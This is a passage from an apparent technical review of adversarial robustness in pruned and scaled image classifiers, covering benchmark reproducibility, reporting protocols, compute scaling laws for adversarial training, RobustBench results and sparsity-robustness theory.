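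HARP's lead over HYDRA also varies between experiments. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it grows from 2.1 points at 90% sparsity to 6.7 at 99%, but on ImageNet it only grows from 2.0 to 2.2. The CIFAR-10 results alone would suggest that HARP is especially good at extreme pruning.

The shape of a curve can depend on the network as well as the dataset. On SVHN, HARP's curve is flat for VGG16 but falls by 11 points for ResNet18. Each entry comes from one pruned network, so a single bad training run could have caused that fall. The fall doesn't show up in clean accuracy, which is slightly higher for the ResNet18 at 99% sparsity than at 90%.

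The ImageNet networks may also have had much less training. Zhao and Wressnegger used a faster kind of adversarial training on ImageNet, with 5 epochs of pruning and 25 of retraining instead of 20 and 100. If the benchmark did the same, the shorter training could explain part of the drop at 99%.

Piras and colleagues give no perturbation budget for the ImageNet scores. They state a budget of 8/255 for the benchmark, but Zhao and Wressnegger trained their ImageNet networks at 4/255. The drop from 23.35% to 12.56% is still informative if all three networks faced the same attack, but the scores shouldn't be plotted with ImageNet results from other papers until the budget is known.

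### 81 papers with little in common

The same problem affects research on pruning for clean accuracy, even though it doesn't involve attacks. Blalock and colleagues collected results from 81 pruning papers to find out which methods were best, but concluded that they couldn't tell from the published results.

The papers used 49 datasets and 132 architectures, in 195 combinations. The most common combination, VGG-16 on ImageNet, appeared in only 22 papers. Three of the six most common involved MNIST, whose digits are so easy to classify that results on it may not carry over to other images. Only 37 papers had a result on any of the four most common combinations that didn't involve MNIST.

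The papers rarely made up for this by testing other methods themselves. More than a quarter compared their method with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter with just one. Dozens of methods never appeared in any later comparison. Even on the common combinations, many papers gave a single point for each curve, so two methods often shared no sparsity level. Only one of the results Blalock and colleagues plotted for these combinations included a measure of variation between runs.

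Papers can also use the same name for different networks. There are two versions of the ResNet design, and many authors don't specify which they used. "VGG-16" may mean the original network or a version with smaller or missing final layers. Those layers hold most of the original network's weights, so removing 90% of the weights from one version isn't comparable to removing 90% from the other.

Research on robust compression uses a narrower range of datasets. All eight pruning studies in the review by Pavlitska and colleagues used CIFAR-10. But the six that used standard ResNets covered five different depths, and the studies also differed in their attacks and baselines.

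Blalock and colleagues overlaid ImageNet results from many papers, adjusting the published figures as if every method had started from the same dense network. They acknowledged that this adjustment was imperfect. In their plot, pruning often improved an architecture but usually helped less than switching to a better one. So when a plot combines a pruned ResNet34 from one paper with a pruned ResNet18 from another, some of the gap between them may come from their architectures.

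### What ShrinkBench found

To allow controlled comparisons, Blalock and colleagues wrote ShrinkBench, a library that prunes, retrains and tests networks in a standard way. They used it to prune more than 800 networks with five simple rules. One rule removes weights at random. The other four remove the lowest-scoring weights, either across the whole network or separately in each layer. The score is either the weight's absolute value or the absolute value of the weight times its gradient. The second score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were removed.

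The ranking of the pruning methods depended on the network. On CIFAR-10, the network-wide gradient rule consistently beat layer-by-layer magnitude pruning for a VGG network but consistently lost to it for a ResNet-56. Testing only one of these networks would have suggested a general ranking that was wrong for the other.

Accuracy also varied with the random seed, mostly near the sparsity where it starts to collapse. At a compression ratio of 16, the VGG network pruned with the network-wide gradient rule had 88% accuracy with one seed and 61% with another, although the seed changed only which images were used to calculate the gradients. A curve drawn from one run could therefore show the collapse at the wrong sparsity.

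Overlaying curves from different papers can mislead because the starting network can affect how two methods compare. Blalock and colleagues trained two dense ResNet-56s, A and B, which differed only in the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). They then pruned each network in two ways, removing the smallest weights either across the whole network or layer by layer. The two rules gave similar accuracy on A, but the network-wide rule was more accurate on B at high compression.

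Plotting the change in accuracy from the dense network doesn't correct for differences between starting networks. On such a plot, layer-by-layer pruning of B looked better than network-wide pruning of A, although layer-by-layer pruning never beat network-wide pruning when both started from the same network. Subtracting the dense accuracy only corrects for where each curve begins, but the starting network also affects how quickly accuracy falls.

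### How retraining changes the curve

A pruned network usually needs more training to recover, and papers differ widely in how much they give it. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2023) lists the retraining recipes of recent filter-pruning papers. For ImageNet, the recipes ranged from 20 epochs to at least 180, with initial learning rates of 0.001 or 0.01.

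To measure the effect, they pruned a ResNet34 on 100 of the ImageNet classes. They always removed the filters with the smallest total absolute weight, and kept the total training at 120 epochs. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent for different shares of filters removed. (They pruned only one of the two layers in each block of the network, which is why 95% is survivable.)

| Training | 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
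|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 epochs, prune, 30 more at a rate of 0.0001 | 84.09 | 79.70 | 49.23 | 29.89 |
| 90 epochs, prune, 30 more at a rate of 0.01 | 83.91 | 83.41 | 79.43 | 75.20 |
| 30 epochs, prune, 90 more at a rate of 0.1 | 85.27 | 85.48 | 81.56 | 79.57 |
| Small network from scratch, 120 epochs | 83.68 | 82.90 | 79.37 | 76.67 |

The first two rows use the same pruning rule and the same number of epochs before and after pruning, but different learning rates. The learning rate hardly affects accuracy when 10% of the filters are removed, but changes it by 45 points when 95% are removed. If these rows appeared in separate papers, they would look like two methods, one of which fails under heavy pruning.

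The learning rate can also reverse the comparison between pruning and training a small network from scratch. With half the filters removed, pruning is 3.2 points worse at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 0.5 points better at 0.01. Wang and colleagues point out that a better learning rate might exist for the small network too, so further tuning could change the result again.

Their explanation is that pruning makes a network slower to train, so with a low learning rate it is still far from its best accuracy when the epochs run out. They tested this by training the worst network in the table for another 1,485 epochs at low learning rates, which raised its accuracy from 29.89% to 78.18%. The original schedule had therefore stopped much too early.

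Retraining a pruned network for longer and at a higher learning rate can improve its results, although many researchers had assumed that retraining should be short and gentle to preserve what the network had learned. The filter-pruning method that Li, Kadav and colleagues proposed in 2016 used 20 epochs of retraining on ImageNet at a learning rate of 0.001. Wang and colleagues reran the method on a ResNet50 with 90 epochs and a starting rate of 0.01. The pruned network reached 75.24% accuracy with a theoretical speedup of 2.31. On those two measures, it dominated seven of the ten published results that they listed in the same speed range, all from later papers.

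This means that the published scores are poor evidence of progress in choosing which filters to remove. It doesn't mean that the old method is better than those seven, because some of the seven also had short retraining and might improve by just as much with the new recipe.

These experiments measured clean accuracy after ordinary training. Longer retraining may help less in adversarial training, which is prone to overfitting, so the size of the effect on robust accuracy is uncertain. The risk is greatest at high sparsity, where papers on robust pruning usually claim their largest gains.

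Wang and colleagues found that most papers start from the same dense network as the methods they compare against, but don't use the same retraining. They recommend keeping both the same. If two methods already use different retraining recipes, they suggest testing each method with each recipe, four runs in all. A method that wins under both recipes is probably better at pruning. If each recipe favours a different method, they would give more weight to the highest accuracy reached. That is sensible for someone choosing a network to use, but it ranks combinations of pruning and retraining, so it can't show which pruning method is better.

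### When nobody can reproduce the curve

Rerunning every method under the same conditions would avoid most of these problems, but it requires working code. Piras and colleagues count 11 usable implementations among the 26 adversarial pruning methods they surveyed, although their tables list only ten. They found code for two more methods but couldn't fix the bugs or adapt it to their networks. Readers therefore have only the published curves for over half of the methods.

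Working code didn't always reproduce the published results. On CIFAR-10, the reproduced results fell short by about 5 points for MAD and 15 for RST. On SVHN, the team changed MAD's training procedure but still had to leave four of MAD's six entries blank.

A 5-point shortfall can change a ranking. On ResNet18 at 90% sparsity, MAD ranks ninth of the benchmark's ten methods, with 41.10% robust accuracy. If the whole shortfall applies to that score, the published figure would be about 46.1%, which would put MAD second, ahead of HARP. RST would still be last after a 15-point correction.

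Neither figure can be assumed correct. The original researchers may have published a lucky run, or the benchmark team may have missed a setting that the method needs. Running AutoAttack on the original researchers' saved networks would show whether the published scores were accurate for those networks. It wouldn't show whether other people can train equally good ones, which a company that wants to use the method on its own images also needs to know.

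### A minimal reporting protocol

Blalock and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both recommend reporting practices for pruning. The list below combines the most useful of them with what a test of robustness needs:

| What to publish | Failure that it addresses |
|---|---|
| The saved dense and pruned networks | Nobody can settle the order of ATMC and HARP from their published scores |
| The attack, its settings, and the training and test budgets for every score | The benchmark's ImageNet scores have no stated budget |
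| The exact architecture, with remaining weights per layer, storage including positions, and multiply-adds | "VGG-16" names several networks, and ATMC may need more storage than HARP with fewer weights |
| Clean and robust accuracy of a dense network shared by all the methods | Two ResNet-56s gave different rankings, even after subtracting their dense accuracy |
| Epochs and learning rates for every stage, the same for each method where possible | A learning rate changed accuracy by 45 points |
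| At least five sparsities, on at least three pairs of dataset and network | HARP's curve is flat on CIFAR-10 and steep on ImageNet |
| The average and standard deviation over several training runs | Two seeds gave 88% and 61% |
| Code that reproduces the main table | MAD and RST fell short by about 5 and 15 points |

Blalock and colleagues suggest compression ratios of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. This range is too narrow for robust pruning because a ratio of 32 corresponds to only 96.9% sparsity, and several curves in the benchmark drop between 95% and 99%. Adding a ratio of 100, or 99% sparsity, would cover that region.

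Some of these items take much more work than others. Five sparsities, three pairs and three runs require 45 pruned networks for each method, all with adversarial training, which may be too much for a small laboratory. Publishing the saved networks and the exact settings takes almost no extra work and would let other people correct the attack, the test budget and the unit of size later, so there is little excuse for leaving it out.

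Recent papers discussed earlier follow parts of such a protocol. *S2AP* (2025) comes closest, since it uses AutoAttack at a stated budget and reports standard deviations. Da Silva and colleagues (2025) cover enough dataset–network pairs, but their corruption scores don't share a scale across architectures. He and Chen (2026) matched the training images of their pruning baselines to those of their own method, but they used a different kind of robustness test, so their results can't be plotted as accuracy under AutoAttack without retesting the networks.

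## Training compute against robust accuracy

So far, the efficiency axis has measured the finished network. Some plots instead use the FLOPs spent on training, to show how much robust accuracy improves with more compute. A network can be low on one measure and high on the other, since a small network trained for a long time may use as much compute as a large one trained briefly.

### How attack steps multiply the cost

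*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures the compute for a training update in forward passes, where one forward pass is one run of the network on one image. An ordinary update takes about three, one for the forward pass and about two for the backward pass, which computes gradients for both the weights and the values passed between layers. An attack step doesn't need gradients for the weights, so it takes about two forward passes in total.

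Their networks use a training loss called TRADES, which adds two terms:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first is the usual loss on the clean picture. The second measures how far an attack can shift the network's probabilities f away from those it gives the clean picture, and β sets how much that matters. With ten attack steps, one update costs:

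| Part of the update | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps | 20 |
| Clean probabilities for the attack to compare with | 1 |
| Clean and attacked pictures for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

That is nine times the compute of an ordinary update. The total for k steps is 2k + 7, so even a one-step attack triples the compute.

The background section gives the seven-step training of Mądry and colleagues as about eight times the compute of ordinary training, which assumes that an attack step takes as much compute as a full update. An attack step doesn't need gradients for the weights, and leaving them out reduces the total to the equivalent of 17 forward passes per update, compared with 3 for ordinary training, or 5.7 times as much.

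### 320 networks and a nearly flat curve

For *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 to see how far compute alone could raise robust accuracy. All were WideResNets, a wider version of ResNet, in four sizes from 36 million to 266 million weights. The team varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps (from 1 to 10) and the length of training (100 or 400 epochs). Some networks also trained on a million images from a generative model.

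The training budgets spanned a factor of about 100. The team divided this range into 19 bins, took the best AutoAttack score in each, and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times (\text{FLOPs})^{0.01}.$$

The constant fits the scores if the formula counts FLOPs in trillions. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, so a network at 60% would reach 61.4%. Electricity use rose nearly in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

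The curve explains 76% of the variation in the bins' best scores, but its published exponent of 0.01 is rounded too coarsely for long forecasts. The study's best network reached 60.14%. If the exponent is exactly 0.01, reaching 73.71% would take about 700 million times as much compute. Exponents of 0.015 and 0.005 both round to about 0.01, but the first would reduce that multiple to under a million and the second would raise it to more than 10^17.

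Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% the following year. By their accounting, that network used about 34 times the compute of the largest run in the 2023 study.

The 2023 curve is so pessimistic because it joins the best results from one set of training recipes. No network in the set trained on more than a million synthetic images or for more than 400 epochs, so the extra compute in the largest runs went mostly to bigger networks and more attack steps. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed part of this, reporting that accuracy rose faster with compute in the networks trained on synthetic images and recommending more work on generating and using such data.

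Their training code may also have lowered the scores. In one setup, they followed a published recipe with a reported accuracy of 63.58%, but their network reached only 59.92%. They checked the code and settings but couldn't find the cause. They ran each setup only once, because one run of the largest network took more than 16 days on four GPUs.

### Adding data to the formula

Bartoldson and colleagues modelled the loss of an adversarially trained WideResNet from its number of weights N, the number of pictures D that it sees in training, and the quality of those pictures:

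$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as it sees more pictures. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited pictures. (This β is an exponent and has nothing to do with the β in TRADES.)

Picture quality enters through the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. Lower is better, and a generator with an FID of 0 would match the real statistics exactly. The best generator in the study had an FID of 1.65. The formula uses

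$$E' = E(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}, \qquad B' = B(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28},$$

with A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The team fitted the main constants to 40 training runs, covering eight network sizes and five amounts of data, and the two FID exponents to runs on three other sets of pictures. The formula then predicted the losses on two further sets that they had kept out of the fit.

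Training compute follows almost exactly from N and D:

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,ND.$$

In a WideResNet, each weight is used in about 145 multiply-adds per forward pass on average, because the network applies each filter at many positions. That is 290 operations per forward pass, or about 7,800 over 27 forward passes. For language models, where training is not adversarial and each weight is used once per word fragment, the usual figure is 6 operations per weight per fragment.

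Their best network had 366 million weights and saw 500 million pictures, which comes to 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, for a loss of about 0.695. A straight line fitted to other runs converts loss to accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

This gives a predicted accuracy of 73.6% under the study's 40-step PGD attack, or about 72.6% under AutoAttack, which usually leaves accuracy about a point lower. The measured AutoAttack accuracy was 73.71%, about a point higher than predicted, possibly because the team mixed in one real image for every seven synthetic ones.

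More than four-fifths of the predicted loss is E′, which extra compute can't reduce. The formula predicts that another tenfold increase in compute would raise accuracy by about 2.4 points. The 2023 power law predicts a gain of 1.7 points from the same starting score. The two studies therefore roughly agree on the gain from the next tenfold increase, although the older curve was far too low.

### Smaller networks, longer training

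The formula also gives the best way to split a fixed compute budget between network size (N) and the amount of data (D). With good synthetic images, N and D should grow at nearly the same rate, so with a hundred times more compute, the best network has roughly ten times as many weights and trains on roughly ten times as many images.

The previous record holder for this architecture didn't follow that rule. Zekai Wang and colleagues trained it in 2023 with 267 million weights, and it reached 70.69% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training compute on a network with 79 million weights, so they could train it on about 340 million images instead of 100 million. Their network reached 71.59%.

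Before that, researchers had been building networks that were too large for the amount of data they used, so a reader of the empirical frontier could have wrongly concluded that 70.69% robust accuracy required 267 million weights at that budget.

The formula is useful for engineers who want an even smaller network, because it estimates how much longer that network must train to reach the same loss. The table starts from the best size for any given budget and uses the rounded constants above:

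| Size, relative to the best | Pictures needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 1× |
| 1/2 | 2.3× | 1.14× |
| 1/4 | 7.9× | 2.0× |
| 1/8 | 67× | 8.4× |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the network's size increases the training compute needed by about 10%, close to the 14% here. A company that expects to run a classifier billions of times would accept this one-time increase, because the smaller network uses less compute on every run. But the extra training compute rises steeply as the network shrinks further. Below about one-twentieth of the best size, the first term is so large that no amount of data can bring the loss down to the target.

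The lower rows of the table are probably too optimistic. The team excluded small networks trained on large amounts of good data from the fit because their losses were higher than the formula predicted. Someone using the lower rows would build networks of this kind.

### How the choice of formula decides the forecast

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three formulas to their runs. The first is a power law through the lowest loss at each budget, with no floor. The second is the formula above. The third also has a floor, but lets poor pictures limit the benefit of more data sooner. Here are their predictions for 10²⁵ FLOPs, using pictures with an FID of 1.76, with the loss converted to accuracy by the same straight line:

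| Formula | Predicted loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor | 0.50 | 88% |
| Three terms | 0.61 | 80% |
| Three terms, stronger data limit | 0.63 | 79% |

The forecasts differ by more than nine points, even though all three formulas were meant to describe the same kind of training. The budget is about 40,000 times that of the largest run on these images, so the runs can't show which forecast is right.

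A power law without a floor must also fail eventually. The 2023 power law would predict more than 100% accuracy after another 22 tenfold increases in training compute. A loss that keeps falling towards zero also leads to an impossible accuracy, because the straight line converts a loss of zero into 126%.

The second formula levels off as compute grows. With unlimited compute and perfect synthetic images (an FID of 0), the remaining loss is 0.48, which converts to a robust accuracy of 89.8%. The study's claim that robust accuracy will plateau near 90% comes from this figure. With the generators the team had, the remaining loss is about 0.56 and the ceiling is about 84%. The third formula gives 87% at an FID of 0.

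All these ceilings also assume that the straight line holds at losses far below any the team observed. The forecast of slow gains from scaling is much better supported than any particular ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with perfect images, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of 2024.

### When the attack changes what the picture shows

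A ceiling below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that some test images are impossible to classify correctly. If an attack turns a horse into something that looks like a dog, the benchmark still counts only "horse" as correct.

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such cases among the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can process pictures, chose one of the ten labels for each picture and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the clean versions. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked pictures.

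The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

Crediting the human participants with all 7,371 attacked images that the network classified correctly gives them an average accuracy of 90.46% on the whole test set. This is close to the 89.8% ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat the match as support for that ceiling.

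The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The raters never saw the 7,371 pictures and would probably have mislabeled some of them. The attack also targeted the network, and one aimed at people might have lowered their scores further. Finally, a limit on human accuracy need not apply to networks, because the benchmark counts the original label as correct even when people no longer see that object.

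The number of invalid pictures is also uncertain. Three people from one research group are too few to settle what a blurry, 32-pixel-wide picture shows, and they knew the purpose of the study. GPT-4 labelled only 44% of the pictures correctly, yet its vote could make a picture count as valid. A stricter or looser rule for validity would have changed the count.

Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. But the team looked for invalid pictures only among the network's failures. Some of the pictures it classified correctly may also be invalid, and removing those would lower the score. A fair version of the benchmark would need people to check the attacked pictures without knowing which ones had fooled the network.

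Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that 100% is the right target at 8/255. Part of the gap between 73.71% and 100% comes from the test itself, and more compute is unlikely to close that part in any useful way.

### Costs that the axis leaves out

Neither study's FLOP count includes the compute used to generate the synthetic images. Debenedetti and colleagues considered this compute negligible, and noted that many training runs can share the same images and that trained generators are freely available.

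Leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic pictures was reasonable for a million pictures, but it may not be for 300 million. The longest training runs in the 2023 study processed about 20 million pictures. If one generator step takes as much compute as one forward pass of the classifier, and a picture takes 20 steps, generating a million pictures would add only about 4% to the training compute. The best network of 2024 processed 500 million pictures, including 300 million different synthetic ones, and generating those would add 44% under the same assumptions. The real figure depends on the generator, and it falls if many networks share the pictures. But a company that wants a classifier for its own products may have to train a generator first and use its pictures for only one network.

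Searching for good settings takes even more compute. Bartoldson and colleagues used over 10²² FLOPs across all their runs, at least seven times what they used to train their best network. A point on the plot includes only the compute for the winning run and excludes the search that led to it.

The two studies also count the compute for the same training differently. Debenedetti and colleagues counted every backward pass as two forward passes, even within the attack. By that count, a ten-step TRADES update would take about a third more compute than the 27 forward passes above, so their points need adjusting before both studies can go on the same plot.

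### The standings in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, ranks networks by their lowest robust accuracy under any trusted attack. In April 2026, the 73.71% network still led its CIFAR-10 table for 8/255, and the network with 79 million weights was third. The table's newest entries dated from 2024.

The second-placed entry once seemed to have beaten the leader with almost no extra compute. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) took the 73.71% network and modified the values that pass between its layers, replacing any value close enough to its average over the training images with that average. This takes one pass through the training set to measure the averages, plus a search for the right cut-off, and leaves the network's weights unchanged. AutoAttack accuracy rose to 75.28%.

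However, the replaced values have zero slope, which can cause gradient masking. RobustBench lists a lower score of 73.10%, from a stronger attack that uses a substitute slope. This turned the apparent gain of 1.57 points into a loss of 0.61. The same method raised another network's score from 71.07% to 72.08% under AutoAttack, but the stronger attack cut it to 68.94%. Plotted against training compute, the uncorrected scores would have suggested that the method improved robustness with almost no extra compute.

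That table omits a more convincing advance. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers (ViTs) on 50 million synthetic images mixed with real ones (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). The following table compares their networks with the three WideResNets discussed above. The "Formula" column gives the AutoAttack score that the three-term formula predicts for a WideResNet of the same size, minus one point to account for the difference between the attacks.

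| Network | Weights (millions) | Pictures seen (millions) | Training FLOPs (10²⁰) | Clean | AutoAttack | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 100 | 2.1 | 93.25 | 70.69 | 69.5 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 | 340 | 2.1 | 93.11 | 71.59 | 70.2 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 | 500 | 14 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 72.6 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 100 | 1.2 | 94.35 | 71.31 | 68.0 |
| ViT-B/2, longer training | 85 | 300 | 3.5 | 94.92 | 72.52 | 69.8 |
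| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 100 | 4.2 | 94.75 | 72.17 | 69.6 |
| ViT-L/2, longer training | 302 | 500 | 21 | 95.76 | 74.94 | 72.1 |

(The FLOPs are estimates that count 27 forward passes per picture. The text of the transformer paper gives the last score as 74.97%.)

Two of the seven networks are dominated on training compute, clean accuracy and robust accuracy together. The smallest transformer run dominates WideResNet-70-16, and the longer ViT-B/2 run dominates the shorter ViT-L/2 run. Both dominated networks are large and trained on relatively few images, so the advice to train smaller networks for longer seems to hold for transformers too.

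The formula predicts that longer training gains the transformers 1.8 points for ViT-B/2 and 2.5 for ViT-L/2, fairly close to the measured 1.2 and 2.8. But it underestimates all four of their scores by 2.6 to 3.3 points, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 for the WideResNets. Changing the architecture therefore seems to have raised the whole curve by a point or two without changing its slope much.

The transformers' training recipe could explain some of their lead. Wu and colleagues used a different optimizer and a lower β in TRADES. The optimizer probably isn't the main reason, since it improved a smaller WideResNet by only 0.11 points. The WideResNets of 2024 were trained on better synthetic images, which makes the transformers' lead more impressive.

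These results show that a formula fitted to one architecture doesn't describe the attainable frontier. They don't test the predicted ceiling, since 75% is well below even the 84% limit for existing generators.

Other recent scaling studies use different robustness tests. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 image models on tests that include random perturbations and geometric masks, so its scores don't belong on a plot of AutoAttack accuracy.

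*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much compute adversarial training needs to bring text classifiers, including a spam filter, to a fixed level of robustness. The target is for at most 10% of attacks to succeed, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. In the spam experiment, the compute needed grew as N^0.60, where N is model size, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. When training used a weaker attack, no model reached the target.

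A similar experiment on images could show how to reach a given robust accuracy, say 70%, with the least training compute. The table above gives part of the answer, because ViT-B/2 exceeds 70% with slightly more than half the training compute of WideResNet-70-16 and less than a third of its weights.

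## Does compression itself cost robustness?

As ViT-B/2 shows, a smaller network isn't always a weaker one. Plots of pruned networks still lead many readers to conclude that robustness needs more capacity than accuracy, where capacity means the range of functions a network can represent. The argument goes like this:

1. As compression increases, robust accuracy falls before clean accuracy.
2. The training, data and attack stayed the same, so compression caused the fall.
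3. The methods on the plot come close to the best attainable result at each size.
4. Robustness therefore needs more capacity than accuracy.

### Does robust accuracy fall first?

In their review, Pavlitska and colleagues found fairly consistent reports that, beyond some critical compression ratio, robustness falls before accuracy does. Some researchers inferred from this that robustness needs more capacity. But the review also covers an unpublished 2018 study by Luyu Wang and colleagues, in which a network with 80–94% of its weights removed was less accurate on clean images than the original but more robust.

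The benchmark by Piras and colleagues gives dense scores for five methods, each on two architectures. On CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, robust accuracy was below the dense score in nine of the ten cases. In seven of those nine, robust accuracy did worse than clean accuracy, which rose in five cases and fell by less in two. Clean accuracy fell by more in the other two, both of which used MAD. In the tenth case, HYDRA on VGG16, both accuracies rose.

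Whether clean or robust accuracy falls more can also depend on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of the dense model's accuracy. At 99% sparsity, RADMM's ResNet18 loses 7.9 points of clean accuracy and 7.2 points of robust accuracy, which are 10% and 16% of the dense model's scores.

SVHN provides a counterexample to the idea that compression always costs robustness. These are clean and robust accuracies, in per cent, for ResNet18 pruned with HARP:

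| Dataset | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.38 / 45.40 | 83.38 / 45.69 | 83.11 / 45.50 |
| SVHN | 90.70 / 42.08 | 92.96 / 45.39 | 92.75 / 45.95 | 93.38 / 34.42 |

In HARP, removing 90% of the weights raised robust accuracy on SVHN by 3.3 points. Its three filter-pruned networks also scored above 45%, so the gain isn't limited to one unusually good pruned network. But all these comparisons use the same dense network, which may have scored unusually low. HYDRA's dense ResNet18 reached 44.67% on SVHN, and compared with that score, HARP's gain at 90% sparsity is only 0.7 points.

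The SVHN network does fit the usual order at 99% sparsity, where its robust accuracy is 7.7 points below the dense network's and its clean accuracy is the highest in the row.

### Did anything else change?

The extra training that pruned networks usually get can raise or lower robust accuracy even if the missing weights make no difference.

One reason is robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks during adversarial training and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. According to *Recent Advances in Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter demonstrated this in 2020 and found that stopping training early preserves robustness.

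Suppose a dense network's robust accuracy peaks at 50% after 100 epochs and would fall to 46% after 200. Researchers stop training it at 100 epochs, prune a copy, and train the copy for another 100. If the copy scores 46%, pruning seems to have lowered robust accuracy by 4 points, but the dense network would have lost the same 4 points with the extra training. If they instead train the dense network for all 200 epochs and the pruned one scores 48%, pruning seems to add 2 points, but stopping the dense network at 100 epochs would have added 4.

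HARP's CIFAR-10 results look more like overtraining than a shortage of weights. Clean accuracy rose by 2 points while robust accuracy fell by 4, whereas having too few weights should hurt both. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues saw the same pattern when fine-tuning unpruned, pretrained classifiers. Testing whether overtraining explains HARP's drop in robust accuracy would require giving a dense network the same extra training.

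Pruning can also act as regularization by discouraging a network from memorising its training pictures. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022), which introduced RobustBird and FlyingBird, reports that adversarially trained dense networks have much higher robust accuracy on training pictures than on test pictures, and that sparsity narrows this gap. A pruned network may therefore do better on the test set even though it can represent fewer functions. Stronger weight decay, earlier stopping or more data might give the dense network the same benefit.

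### Are the curves close to the limit?

If a pruned network is robust, its remaining weights are enough for that level of robustness, but if it is not robust, we can conclude only that one method failed to find good weights.

At 99% sparsity, for example, the benchmark's ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 has 30.0% robust accuracy with equal magnitude pruning in every layer and 45.5% with HARP. Relative to HARP's dense network, the apparent loss from compression is 19 points with equal pruning and 4 points with HARP, although both methods leave the same number of weights. No one has shown that a better method couldn't eliminate the remaining 4-point loss.

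Other results also suggest that the measured curves lie below what is achievable. Ye and colleagues failed to train one network shape from scratch but found good weights for it by pruning a larger network. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of smaller networks by training them on more images. Pavlitska and colleagues report that Sehwag and colleagues found highly robust subnetworks inside non-robust networks.

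The curves therefore can't establish the conclusion, though it might still be true. Three theoretical papers study the question using the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose the correct label's score is 6 higher than that of the next-highest label, and this gap has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Then no change to the input smaller than 3 can switch the network's prediction to that other label. A smaller constant gives a stronger guarantee, provided the gap doesn't shrink as well.

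### Why some sparsity might help

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, began with a classifier that chooses between two labels by the sign of a weighted sum, w·x. They assumed that the two classes are equally common and that the classifier has the same accuracy t on both. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average correctly classified picture in each class. Then

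$$r_2 = \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad r_\infty \le \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)}{\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1}.$$

Here $r_2$ is the average ℓ2 distance from an image to the decision boundary, counting misclassified images as zero, and $r_\infty$ is the accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε.

Sparsity matters for the ℓ∞ attack because that attack can use every nonzero weight at once. A classifier with 100 weights of 0.1 and one with 25 weights of 0.2 both have $\|w\|_2 = 1$, but $\|w\|_1$ is 10 for the first and 5 for the second. The same ℓ∞ attack therefore moves the second classifier's score half as far. Sparsity gives no such advantage against an ℓ2 attack, which moves both scores equally far.

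For networks with several layers, Guo and colleagues assumed that each weight in a layer is removed independently with a fixed probability. They proved an upper bound on the average local Lipschitz constant (the constant for images close to a given one), and this bound falls as the probability of removal rises.

This theorem has limited relevance to real pruning, which removes weights selectively and then retrains the rest. It also covers only the Lipschitz constant. Removing all the weights would reduce that constant to zero, but it would also eliminate the correct label's lead over the other labels. The theorem can't be used to predict the sparsity at which pruning starts to hurt, so that part of their case relies on experiments.

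They pruned networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 in rounds, removing the smallest weights and retraining each time. Robustness rose up to some level of sparsity and then fell, sometimes well before clean accuracy did. They also tested two very sparse MNIST networks that two of them had published earlier with a colleague:

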